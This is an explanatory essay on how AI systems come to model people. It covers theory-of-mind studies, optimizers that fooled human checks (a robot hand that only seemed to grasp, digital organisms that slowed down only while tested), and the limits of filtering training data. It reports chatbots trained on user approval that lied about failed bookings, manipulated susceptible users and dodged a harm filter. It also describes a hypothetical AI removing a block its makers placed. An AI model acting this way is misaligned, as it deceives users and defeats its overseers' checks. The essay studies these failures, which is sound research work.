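The heads that mattered for outdated beliefs were mostly the same ones that mattered for outdated photos (r = 0.76) and for copied lists in Python (r = 0.90). Sahin and colleagues pushed the activations of 22 belief heads toward "out of date", which shifted the log odds of the answer to a belief question by 20.9 more than a random push did. The shift was 23.2 when they calculated the direction from photographs instead, and 15.6 when they used Python code. A shift of 15.6 multiplies the odds by about six million. When they assigned the same directions to the wrong heads, the effect nearly vanished.

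The transfer was weaker the other way. On questions about photographs, the direction from belief stories had 68 percent of the effect of the direction from photographs, and the direction from code had 23 percent. The three tasks therefore share a mechanism but may use it differently. Sahin and colleagues also caution that other circuits could deal only with beliefs, and that their stories followed just three templates.

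### Damaging a few parameters

Wu and colleagues looked for the parameters that theory of mind depends on. They calculated how sensitive a model's performance on false-belief stories was to each parameter and selected the ones that mattered most. They left out those that also mattered most for predicting ordinary text, and replaced the rest of the selected parameters with an average value.

Changing selected parameters, at most five in every 100,000, lowered average scores on tests like Kosinski's from 62 to 49 percent in Llama-3-8B and from 67 to 43 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. Changing random parameters had no such effect. Both models had only been pretrained, so at least some of the ability these tests measure came from learning to predict text.

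Damaging these parameters also made models worse at repeating a passage word for word and at a broad exam of general knowledge, so the parameters aren't specific to theory of mind. Wu and colleagues traced the harm to how most of the models represent word order. These models rotate the activations for each word by an angle that depends on its position, which lets attention heads use the distance between words. Damaging the sensitive parameters disturbs the activations that this rotation relies on. In Jamba, which doesn't use rotation, the same procedure raised the score from 62 to 63 percent.

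The reported drops are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried about 25 levels of damage for each model and reported the one that reduced theory-of-mind performance most. Still, the result fits the lookback mechanism, since a model that identifies characters and drinks by their order of appearance will probably have trouble with beliefs if it can no longer track that order.

### Attributing beliefs or keeping records

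One reading of these findings is that language models do bookkeeping, in which they record which value goes with which name, note when a record is out of date, and look up the right entry. This doesn't require a concept of a mind. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) shows how much bookkeeping can do. Its method uses a language model only to translate a story into a starting situation and a list of actions, written in a formal language that ordinary software can process. The paper notes that it is hard to tell from a correct final answer whether a model succeeded by parsing the story, tracking the situation or reasoning about beliefs.

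However, much of attributing beliefs consists of keeping a separate record of what each character has seen and using it to predict what she will do. A mechanism that does this may still be about beliefs even if it also handles photographs.

The difference should show in what else the record affects. A photograph of a truck on Elm Avenue has no further consequences, whereas Alice's belief that the truck is there, together with her wish for tacos, leads her to drive there, tell a friend to meet her, and be surprised when the street is empty. If changing a model's representation of Alice's belief changed its predictions of all three, but not its answer about where the truck really is, the model would meet the standard for the fourth grade.

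Zhu and colleagues found a direction using questions about beliefs, then applied it to questions about what characters would do. Mistral's accuracy on the false-belief versions rose from 30 to 40 percent, compared with 31 percent for a random direction. The effect is real but small. Models clearly represent who knows what in simple stories, using general-purpose mechanisms. The evidence that this information works like a belief in their other predictions is much weaker.

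The studies of model internals by Zhu, Prakash, Sahin and their colleagues also used only post-trained models, so they can't show whether training on prediction alone would have produced the same mechanisms.

### Adapting to a partner

Answering questions about what someone believes is sometimes called literal theory of mind. Functional theory of mind is using knowledge of what someone believes to decide how to act, for instance by explaining a joke to the one person who missed its setup. A system could answer the questions correctly and still fail to act on that knowledge, just as someone can pass a written driving test and be unable to drive.

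Even in reading comprehension, some older models were better at identifying a character's false belief than at predicting what the character would do. In scores listed by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly identified the belief 98 percent of the time and the action 81 percent of the time. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 69 and 19 percent. GPT-3.5 often failed to predict the action even though it follows almost directly from the belief.

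Interactive tests are more demanding. In the game Decrypto, players must communicate with teammates while considering what both teammates and opponents know. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which language models played worse than both people and simple programs that only compare word meanings. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) tests models on multi-step persuasion, which requires them to act on a listener's beliefs instead of describing them.

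The best models have done well on at least one test of this sort. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could plan and act to give others particular beliefs. On its false-belief tasks, GPT-5 succeeded about 80 percent of the time, people about 55 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 48 percent, which was not significantly different from people. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and older model, never succeeded, although still older models had answered Strachan and colleagues' ordinary false-belief questions almost perfectly. Literal theory of mind therefore seems to predict the functional kind poorly, but some models now have a good deal of both.

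A chatbot's most important partner is its user, who also writes part of the text it reads, so the argument about rutabagas applies here too. Post-training may strengthen a chatbot's tendency to estimate whether a user is, say, a child or a surgeon, because people tend to prefer answers pitched at their level.

This is a reason to expect chatbots to infer their users' traits, and the methods from the chess experiment could test whether they do. Researchers could probe for a user's expertise in conversations where the user never states it, then shift the activations from "expert" to "beginner" and see whether the model starts to explain its terms. If it did, the model would have a type variable for its user, though it might not represent any of the user's beliefs.

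## Optimizers that passed human checks without any idea of a checker

Language models learn a lot about people from their training text, so when a chatbot gets a bad answer past a person, it is hard to tell whether it needed that knowledge. This is easier to judge in simpler systems. A simulated robot hand, some self-copying computer programs and a common rice weed, which has no nervous system, have all got past checks that people carried out or set up.

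### A robot hand that only seemed to grasp

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed a way to train a program when nobody can write a formula for its goal. People watch two clips of the program's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and choose the better one. A separate network, the reward predictor, learns to score behavior in a way that explains these choices. If the scores in the two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that a person will prefer the first clip is

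$$P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}.$$

The program then learns by trial and error to maximize the predicted score. People judge less than 1 percent of its behavior, and the predictor scores the rest. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same project, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object while people judged it through a camera. The robot instead learned to hover its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's position.

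A camera image doesn't record depth. A point at sideways position X, height Y and distance Z from the camera appears at (X/Z, Y/Z), up to a scale factor, so all points on the same line of sight appear at the same spot. A hand halfway to the object can therefore cover it completely.

Suppose the evaluators prefer a hovering hand to an obvious miss 90 percent of the time, or by odds of 9 to 1. By the formula, hovering must score about 2.2 points more than missing, since e^2.2 is about 9. If the evaluators can't tell hovering from a real grasp, they will choose each half the time, so the two will get the same score. But hovering is much easier to learn because the robot doesn't have to control its grip.

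OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. If evaluators could then recognize a real grasp 90 percent of the time, grasping would score 2.2 points more than hovering.

Dharna and colleagues say that such training can lead a model to "deceptively shape what that person sees". The evaluators were misled, but the robot only needed to learn where to put its hand. If the camera never moves, the right place is a fact about the environment, and learning it is the first grade of agent modeling. Moving the evaluators' camera would be a good way to test whether the robot represented what they could see. If it did, it would shift its hand to the new line of sight rather than keep putting it in the old place. However, a robot whose own input came from that camera might pass just by learning to cover the object in the image. OpenAI doesn't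 report running this test.

The training setup did include a model of people, because the reward predictor forecasts their choices. But Christiano and colleagues built that model in, and it can cause a different kind of failure. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, a program playing the video game *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies. The program was exploiting the predictor's errors, and a person watching would have objected. Collecting new comparisons throughout training helps with errors like this, but it wouldn't have helped with the robot hand, because the evaluators would have kept making the same mistake.

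### How repeated review favors hidden flaws

A check can select for the flaws it tends to miss. Suppose a reviewer passes 95 percent of designs with a hidden flaw and 40 percent of designs with a visible one. The engineers start with 1,000 designs of each kind, keep those that pass, and submit them for review again.

| Rounds of review | Hidden flaw | Visible flaw | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
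| 1 | 950 | 400 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 903 | 160 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 857 | 64 | 13 |
| 4 | 815 | 26 | 32 |
| 5 | 774 | 10 | 76 |

In general, if h and v are the two pass rates, the odds after n rounds are

$$\text{odds}_n = \text{odds}_0 \times \left(\frac{h}{v}\right)^n.$$

Nothing in this process represents the reviewer. The designs don't react to being reviewed, and the engineers need only a pass or a fail for each one. But the surviving designs carry information about the reviewer, since anyone who studied them could work out what the reviewer tends to miss.

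Hidden flaws can become common even if they start out rare. If there is one for every thousand visible flaws, the two will be equally common after eight rounds. Over enough rounds, even a tiny difference in pass rates determines which kind dominates. If a reviewer passes 51 percent of one kind and 50 percent of the other, the ratio of the first to the second will grow by a factor of about 400 million after a thousand rounds, provided the engineers keep making copies so that neither kind runs out. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect because it makes rewarded behavior more likely, although it doesn't copy and discard whole designs.

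The table leaves out good designs. If those always pass, review alone will still slowly increase their share relative to designs with hidden flaws. Designs with hidden flaws win out only if they have some other advantage. They may be easier to produce, as hovering was for the robot, or the flaw may help them spread. If they leave 10 percent more copies than good designs, the ratio of flawed to good designs grows by a factor of 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045 per round. Starting from equal numbers, flawed designs will outnumber good ones by about 9 to 1 after 50 rounds.

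### Digital organisms that stopped copying during a test

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how Charles Ofria of Michigan State University ran into this problem while studying evolution in a population of small computer programs that copy themselves. Copying sometimes introduces mutations, and programs that copy themselves faster become more common. Programs can speed up their copying by performing certain tasks.

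Ofria wanted to know how such organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations. Faster copying would have confused the results, so he tried to prevent it. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

Copying speeds stayed constant for a while and then started to rise. Ofria eventually discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied quickly in the main environment.

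He next gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one, so the inputs no longer revealed which environment an organism was in. This helped, but copying speeds kept rising. Some organisms now used the random inputs to perform the speed-boosting tasks only part of the time. One that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of looking slow in the test.

An invented example shows why that was enough. Say that performing a task doubles the number of copies an organism makes. An organism that performs it in half of all generations makes 1.5 times as many copies as its rivals on average. The system tests it only once, when the mutation first appears, because exact copies contain no new mutation. Compared with a rival lineage that started at the same size, the expected size of its lineage after n generations is

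$$0.5 \times 1.5^n,$$

which is 0.75 after one generation and 1.13 after two. The organism risks deletion once, but it benefits in every later generation.

Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. This worked because it came much closer to measuring what he cared about, whether a lineage was speeding up.

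The first organisms had something like a variable for whether they were in the test, which is more than the robot hand needed. But it was a response to certain inputs, and would presumably have stopped the copying wherever those inputs appeared. It didn't represent Ofria or his reasons for testing. The later organisms passed without such a variable, since they had no way to detect the test.

### When a better check leaves another gap

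Ofria's first repair failed in a common way. Lehman and colleagues also describe a case in which Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its center of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that didn't move. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Some creatures evolved into long poles with a heavy top and scored almost ten times better by falling over headfirst, which swung the bottom block high into the air.

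Tests that people wrote for other people can be especially easy to pass without solving the problem. GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolving it, once had to fix a sorting program whose tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. Nobody had thought to exclude this, because a human programmer would know it wasn't wanted. According to Lehman and colleagues, researchers eventually got useful repairs from GenProg by correcting the tests or forbidding certain behavior.

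These cases resemble the repeated debugging that Kumar and Garrabrant worried about. People noticed each failure here, often by looking at the result instead of the score. But a collection of such stories can include only the failures that someone noticed, so it provides little evidence of how often flawed results pass the checks and remain undetected.

### Weeds that came to resemble rice

Barnyard grass is a weed that usually sprawls along the ground and often has red stems. In some Asian rice fields, a different form grows upright and has green stems, like rice. Biologists call this Vavilovian mimicry, after the Russian plant scientist Nikolai Vavilov, who studied how weeds come to resemble crops.

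Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight* explains how this probably happened. Farmers traditionally weeded their paddies by hand and pulled up whatever stood out. The plants that looked most like rice survived more often and left more seed. Over hundreds of generations, this weeding produced a weed that farmers had trouble telling apart from rice.

The arithmetic is almost exactly the same as in the table, with the farmer as the reviewer. A weed only has to survive weeding more often than other weeds do. It doesn't have to outcompete the rice, which is the "good design" in the farmer's eyes, because farmers replant the rice every year.

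Researchers from Zhejiang University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Washington University looked for evidence of this history in the weed's genes. They first had to establish which plants were mimics. In Springer Nature Communities' *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry*, one of the researchers recalls growing more than 800 samples from across China in a paddy in 2017, with three plantings of each, and about 250 of them again the next year to confirm the results.

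The team then compared the genomes of mimics and ordinary barnyard grass from the Yangtze River basin. The mimics had split off from the ordinary form about 1,000 years ago and gone through a genetic bottleneck, so they descended from a fairly small number of plants. Selection had acted on parts of the genome containing 87 genes that probably affect the plant's shape. One of these, *LAZY1*, helps control the angle at which side shoots grow, which affects whether the plant sprawls or stands upright.

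The date fits the region's farming history. During the Song dynasty, the population grew quickly and China's economic center moved toward the Yangtze. Farmers there adopted a fast-ripening rice that allowed two harvests a year, and they may have weeded more intensively as a result.

Genetic evidence can show that selection favored upright plants, but not that weeding was the cause. Upright plants might also get more light in a crowded paddy, though the green stems are harder to explain that way. The mimic has never become widespread in the main rice-growing region of the United States, although ordinary barnyard grass is a major weed there. Kenneth Olsen, a biologist on the team, speculates that this is because American farmers use machines instead of weeding by hand. The researchers don't yet know whether herbicides are now reversing the mimicry in Asia.

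Human checks can also be mechanical. Winnowing machines separate seeds by how far they fly, and false flax, a weed of flax fields, has evolved seeds that fly about as far as flax seeds. The weed can't have passed this check by modeling the machine's beliefs, because the machine has none.

Cameras may have the same effect. Some farmers now use image-recognition software to find and spray weeds. GROW's *Weed Look-Alikes Could Pose Threat to Camera-Based Weed Detection* describes Guy Coleman's greenhouse tests of whether weeds will adapt. Coleman used an algorithm that classifies plants as wheat or annual ryegrass, a weed of wheat fields. His doctoral thesis, *Opportunities and constraints for image-based weed recognition in large-scale production systems* (2024), reports that two generations of selection for resemblance to wheat changed the ryegrass, with a heritability of 0.43.

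Heritability, written h², determines how much of the parents' advantage reaches their offspring. If the selected parents differ from the average plant by S, the next generation will differ by about

$$R = h^2 S.$$

If the surviving ryegrass scores 10 points above average on a scale of resemblance to wheat, its offspring will score about 4.3 points above average. That is fast compared with centuries of hand weeding, though selection can be much stricter in a greenhouse than in a field. Eugene Law, a weed ecologist whom GROW also interviewed, points out that sensors can measure infrared light as well as visible color and shape. This would add information the check lacked, as the white lines around the robot hand did.

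### Chatbots trained on their users' approval

Unlike the robot, the organisms and the weeds, chatbots have a concept of people, or something close to it, before anyone trains them on human approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of this training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developer had already trained to be safe. They had it talk with simulated users, played by other language models, who rated its answers with the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. They then trained it on these ratings and repeated the process. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds.

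In one scenario, a user asks for help booking a trip, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tend to give bad ratings when they are told about the error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The robot hand succeeded in much the same way, since in both cases the rater sees only part of what happened.

In another scenario, users discuss personal problems, such as a temptation to use drugs. Most of them reward sensible advice, but a few reward the chatbot for encouraging them. Even when only 2 percent of users did this, the chatbot learned to encourage them and give sensible advice to everyone else.

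Suppose, as a simplification, that the 2 percent of users who are susceptible approve only of encouragement and the rest approve only of sensible advice. A chatbot that always gives sensible advice will please 98 percent of users, while one that can tell the two groups apart can please everyone. Telling users apart therefore raises approval by only 2 percentage points, but that was enough for training to produce the behavior.

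Like the agents that adapted to different opponents, the chatbot must have had some kind of type variable, though its behavior is the only evidence for this.

Such narrow targeting is also hard to detect. If 2 percent of users are susceptible, someone who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36 percent chance of seeing none of them. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't distinguish the chatbot trained with that share of susceptible users from the original.

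Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when the examples made up 75 percent of the data. Having a second language model discard harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking scenario, however, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and learned to talk users out of the trip instead, which the second model was less likely to flag. As with Krcah's jumping creatures, a stricter check led to a different way of getting around it.

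Williams and colleagues also let a trained chatbot reason in private before answering. It nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, and was often willing to manipulate users for their supposed benefit. The researchers caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

No real users took part, and the simulated ones may have been easier to exploit. Williams and colleagues point to a study by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and programming questions. Williams and colleagues argue that paid evaluators should be harder to exploit than users. A model usually has no information about which evaluator will rate its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many evaluators share. But users reveal personal information in the conversation, and the model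 can adapt to it.

It's less clear how much the chatbot's knowledge of people contributed. It probably made fluent encouragement and plausible excuses available from the start, whereas useful traits in the weeds had to arise by mutation. But the training method found better-rated answers only by random sampling and didn't require the chatbot to plan how to influence anyone. The chatbot also didn't need to be told who was easy to influence. The researchers originally described susceptible users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, but it still learned to target them when the descriptions left out their gullibility. Any detail that reliably distinguished these users could have served as a cue, whether or not the chatbot understood why they rated answers as they did.

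## Attempts to keep knowledge of people out of a system

Someone who wants a powerful AI with no concept of people could forbid it to model them or train it on data that reveals little about them. Researchers have mostly proposed the first approach without trying it. They have tried restricting training data, but to keep out subjects much narrower than people.

### The basement and the number 333

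Yudkowsky calls the general idea epistemic exclusion. *Epistemic exclusion* (2015) defines it as a limit that stops an AI from modeling some part of reality, or allows only models too crude to predict that part as well as the AI otherwise could. One example is the behaviorist genie, which has a short list of approved models of people. Ideally the AI also wouldn't want to model the forbidden part, since otherwise it might remove the limit if it got the chance.

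Yudkowsky asks how to build an AI that predicts everything else in the world very well but doesn't know what is in your basement. This is hard because most facts are connected to many others. Suppose the AI has to predict your electricity bill and there is an old freezer in the basement. Even after it accounts for every appliance upstairs, its forecasts are 60 kilowatt-hours too low each month. If it learns to add 60, and a bit more in summer, it has something that functions as a model of the freezer, though nothing in it is labeled "basement". Yudkowsky expects many simple attempts to exclude knowledge to fail in this way.

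His other example is a brilliant mathematician that never knows whether 333 is a prime number. 333 is not prime, because its digits add up to 9, and any number whose digits add up to a multiple of 9 is divisible by 9. The mathematician would have to ignore this rule for 333 while using it for 332 and 334. It would also have a problem if someone asked it to multiply 3 by (100 + 10 + 1), because the answer shows that 333 is divisible by 3.

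An AI that has to predict traffic without modeling drivers can learn that a road fills up at five o'clock, which is only the first grade of agent modeling. To predict what happens after a radio station reports an accident, it will do better with a variable that rises when drivers have heard the news, and that variable plays part of the role of a belief.

Yudkowsky concedes that a partial exclusion may be enough. People would want one for some practical reason, so some level of ignorance should be good enough for that purpose, and the AI could also give up some accuracy on other subjects. Kumar and Garrabrant, however, argue in *Thoughts on Human Models* that if modeling humans is a bad idea, it is best not to do it at all, and that designers should probably decide this early.

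A forum post, *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, gives a reason to doubt that an exclusion would last. In its scenario, an AI slightly smarter than its makers notices that it can't think about distant alien superintelligences. The block looks like its makers' work, but an enemy could have planted it and made it look that way, so the AI removes it. The post's author admits that one scenario doesn't settle much. An AI that couldn't think about people would have even more reason to notice the gap, since people made its hardware and wrote its instructions.

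### What puzzles reveal about their authors

Kumar and Garrabrant's warning that even abstract puzzles contain information about their designers is easy to confirm with multiple-choice tests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used a biology test with four choices per question, where random guessing scores 25 percent. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent, evidently because the experts who wrote the questions tended to word the right answer more fully than the wrong ones. A program trained only to score well on this test could learn to favor long answers without any idea that someone wrote the questions.

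Math contests probably reveal more about people. The answer is usually a neat number, the solution usually needs every fact in the question, and the last problem is usually the hardest. A program that learns these patterns will score better, and together the patterns reflect a fair amount about what contest writers find elegant and expect of a solver.

Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training AI in procedurally generated virtual worlds, which software builds from rules and random numbers. They think an AI trained this way is much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. This is plausible, but they offer no experimental evidence for it.

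### Hiding people from a system that answers their questions

Christiano (2021), in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, considered whether withholding information about people from an AI could lead it to answer questions honestly. Suppose people train an AI by rewarding answers that look right to them. It could learn to answer honestly, or it could learn to predict what a human would say. The two policies give different answers wherever people are wrong, and in those cases predicting the human answer earns more reward. An AI that knew too little about people to predict their answers might have to answer honestly instead.

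Christiano rejected the idea for three reasons. First, some information will leak from the environment, because human artifacts reveal how people reason and which concepts come naturally to them. Second, the training itself reveals how people see the world. If the trainers keep rewarding answers that count whales as fish, the AI learns how they classify animals. Third, he generally distrusted "security through obscurity", which here means relying on a fixed set of facts to stay hidden from an increasingly sophisticated system. He preferred methods that would work even if the AI had a good model of people, and said he might return to hiding information if every other approach failed.

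The comments under his post discuss how one might enforce the ignorance. A second network, the adversary, would try to extract facts about people from the AI's activations, and training would continue until it failed. But this only works if the adversary doesn't know the facts already. The mutual information between a fact X and the activations Z is

$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X \mid Z)$$

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X beforehand and H(X | Z) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing Z. For a chess player's skill, H(X) is large because skill varies between games. What humans in general are like never varies, so both terms are zero, and so is the measure, however much the AI knows. To get around this, researchers would have to repeat the whole training in many worlds with different kinds of humans. They could instead give the adversary too little time or computing power to learn the facts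 for itself, but then the AI might easily hide what it knows from so weak an adversary.

### Filtering one subject out of the training data

A network can lack the word for something, the data about it, or a representation of it. The training data for Karvonen's chess networks never included the word "skill", but the moves were data about skill, so the networks learned to represent it. Deleting the word for something therefore isn't enough to keep a network from representing it. Deleting the data about it is more promising, and O'Brien and colleagues tested how well that works.

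"Deep Ignorance" aimed to produce language models that understood ordinary biology but lacked knowledge related to biological weapons. It trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). Its stronger filter removed every document with at least two blocklisted terms, 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. On a test of weapons-related knowledge, in a version that didn't show the answer choices side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their performance on unrelated subjects didn't suffer.

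This ignorance was hard to undo. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the missing subject, over ten times as much as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. But the filtered models still did well when given a passage containing the answer. An AI that knew nothing about its overseers might similarly learn what it needed from one memo about how they work.

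O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. When other teams filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into bad behavior. A concept of people is far from precise or rare. A blocklist containing "she", "said" and "wanted" would delete nearly every novel, newspaper and email.

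*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) comes closer to removing a whole kind of agent. It used a blocklist to remove discussion of AI systems from the training text, and the models misbehaved less. Adding made-up examples of well-behaved AI, about 1 percent of the text, reduced misbehavior far more. The blocklist result suggests that filtering can affect a model's tendencies after all. It doesn't show that the models lacked a concept of an AI, which they could have pieced together from the remaining text about people and machines.

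### What remains after the data is gone

Deleting whole documents discards a lot of harmless text and can miss a stray sentence in a document about something else. GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French because some of its English training documents quoted a little French. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, in models with up to 1.8 billion parameters.

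The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. Deleting whole documents instead had less effect, leaving a model that did as well as an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Both methods worked better on larger models. When asked medical questions, the filtered models produced statements such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

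Even so, a linear probe could tell medical tokens from other tokens in these models' activations almost as well as in a normal model. It did much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford think the models were separating what they had trained on from what they hadn't. A network without data about a subject may thus represent the subject's boundaries but little of its content. This separation helped when they taught the models to refuse medical questions. It could be a drawback for an AI that isn't supposed to know about people, because in the forum post's scenario a visible gap reveals the exclusion.

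### Filtering out everything after a certain year

Some researchers have tried a much broader exclusion by training "vintage" language models only on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, filtered for anachronisms. An earlier, smaller version could still identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name several of his laws. The larger one can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can get into the training text through misdated documents or modern introductions to old books.

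In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) measured leakage in a model trained on text from 1700 to 1913. They asked it about 1,168 later events. One version got the year right and added correct information for 0.1 percent of them, or about one event. The same version did so for only 6.2 percent of the events before the cutoff, so its failure to describe a later event is weak evidence that nothing about the event got into its training text.

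The researchers traced two leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals and other series that had started before 1913. Library records gave the year a series began, so the filter let later volumes through. Luo and colleagues warn that social values from after 1913 may also have leaked and would be much harder to detect. One question can show whether a model knows when Czechoslovakia was founded, but most knowledge of people, such as an understanding of embarrassment, can't be tested with a single question.

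*Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model with a training cutoff of 1840. It usefully points out that a cleaned collection of text is evidence about the data, and that evidence from the model is also needed. Its test measures how well the model predicts historical records of later years. But other models of older text also predicted later records less well, whether or not their training text ended in 1840, so the test couldn't isolate the effect of the cutoff.

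### Piecing together a censored fact

Even if a filter removes every statement of a fact, the remaining text may contain scattered hints that imply it. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether language models can combine such hints. They gave five famous cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and trained GPT-3.5 on statements of each one's distance and direction from known cities. One statement might put City 50337 about 16,900 kilometers from Sydney, which places it somewhere on a circle. A second distance usually narrows it to two points, and a third shows which is correct. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometers away, so no single statement gave the answer.

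After training the model on about 5,000 statements per city, the researchers asked it which city each code name stood for, without showing it any of the distances. It named the right city 56 percent of the time. It could also often distinguish the city's typical food from foods typical of neighboring countries, although nothing in this training mentioned food.

In another task, models saw individual coin flips and had to work out how biased each coin was. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90 percent confidence, a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time from one that lands heads 80 percent of the time. The researchers could tell which coin a model had trained on from the probability it gave to a bias of 0.8, for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight versions of GPT-4. The models had evidently combined over a hundred examples without writing out any reasoning.

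Later work found that models infer things closer to a person's character. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes a study in which models trained to make risky choices could then report that they were risk-seeking. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites evidence that models absorb more from sources that have proved reliable than from sources that have proved unreliable. This resembles having a variable for what type of person wrote the text.

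Treutlein and colleagues stress that the ability was unreliable, especially for complicated patterns, and that they had designed their data to bring it out. A bigger obstacle to applying the result to people is that GPT-3.5 already had a concept of Paris and only had to link City 50337 to it. A system without a concept of people would have nothing to match the hints to, so it would have to form the concept from scratch.

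There is little evidence that language models can work out knowledge missing from their training data. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) trained a small model on astronomy that puts the Earth at the center, but its results don't show that such a model can work out that the Earth moves. Levine and colleagues gave their vintage models a few examples of Python, a programming language created decades after the models' 1930 cutoff. The models solved some new problems, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best case, a model turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus to a minus.

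These experiments tested whether a model can infer a missing idea from a limited amount of text. An AI that deals with the effects of human behavior throughout its training gets far more evidence about people, as Karvonen's networks did about skill.

### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

A filter also can't remove information that nobody can see. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered what they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the setup. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction, but it becomes more likely to name the cat when asked for its favorite animal.

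Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. It appeared when they trained a small set of added parameters, a common shortcut called LoRA, but not when they trained the whole network. It also depended on the standing instructions at the start of the conversation. Before training, one student mentioned wolves in 9 percent of its answers. After training, it mentioned them in 50 percent when these instructions matched the ones from its training, and in 13 percent when there were none.

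*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the teacher and student must also start from the same initial parameters. If so, the problem would be easy to avoid. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some transfer between quite different models, and also when a whole network was trained. The table shows how often a student favored the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and by how much in those cases.

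| Teacher and student | Share of runs | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect can occur without related models, but it is then usually tiny. The disagreement about training the whole network may come from differences between the models, since Nief and colleagues mainly used chatbots with billions of parameters, while Tang and colleagues' Pythia models mostly had 160 million.

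Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that kept only the frequency of each number. In Pythia, 40 to 92 percent of the effect remained. A search of those lists for references to animals would find none, because the preference was encoded in how often each number appeared.

The student models already had concepts of the animals and acquired only a preference among them, which is much less than learning a new concept. Still, developers often train new models on the output of older ones. If the older model learned from human text, its solutions to math problems could carry traces of that text that no filter for words about people would catch.

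### Three kinds of training data

Human text, human-made problems with automatic scoring, and simulated worlds without people differ a lot in what they reveal.

| Training data | What it reveals about people |
|---|---|
| Human text | What people believe, want, know and get wrong, in almost every document |
| Human-made problems with automatic scoring | What people think is worth asking, how they write questions, and what their checks overlook |
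| Simulated worlds without people | What the designers chose to simulate and reward |

Filtering is very unlikely to keep a concept of people out of a system trained on human text. Even filters that remove a narrow subject well let some facts through, and nearly all human text contains information about people.

Human-made problems are better for this purpose because a program can do well on them with much less information about people. But the program can still learn something from each pass or fail about what the test writers thought to check. GenProg found its empty-list trick from those results alone. Many developers also give up the advantage from the start by applying this kind of training to models that have already learned from human text.

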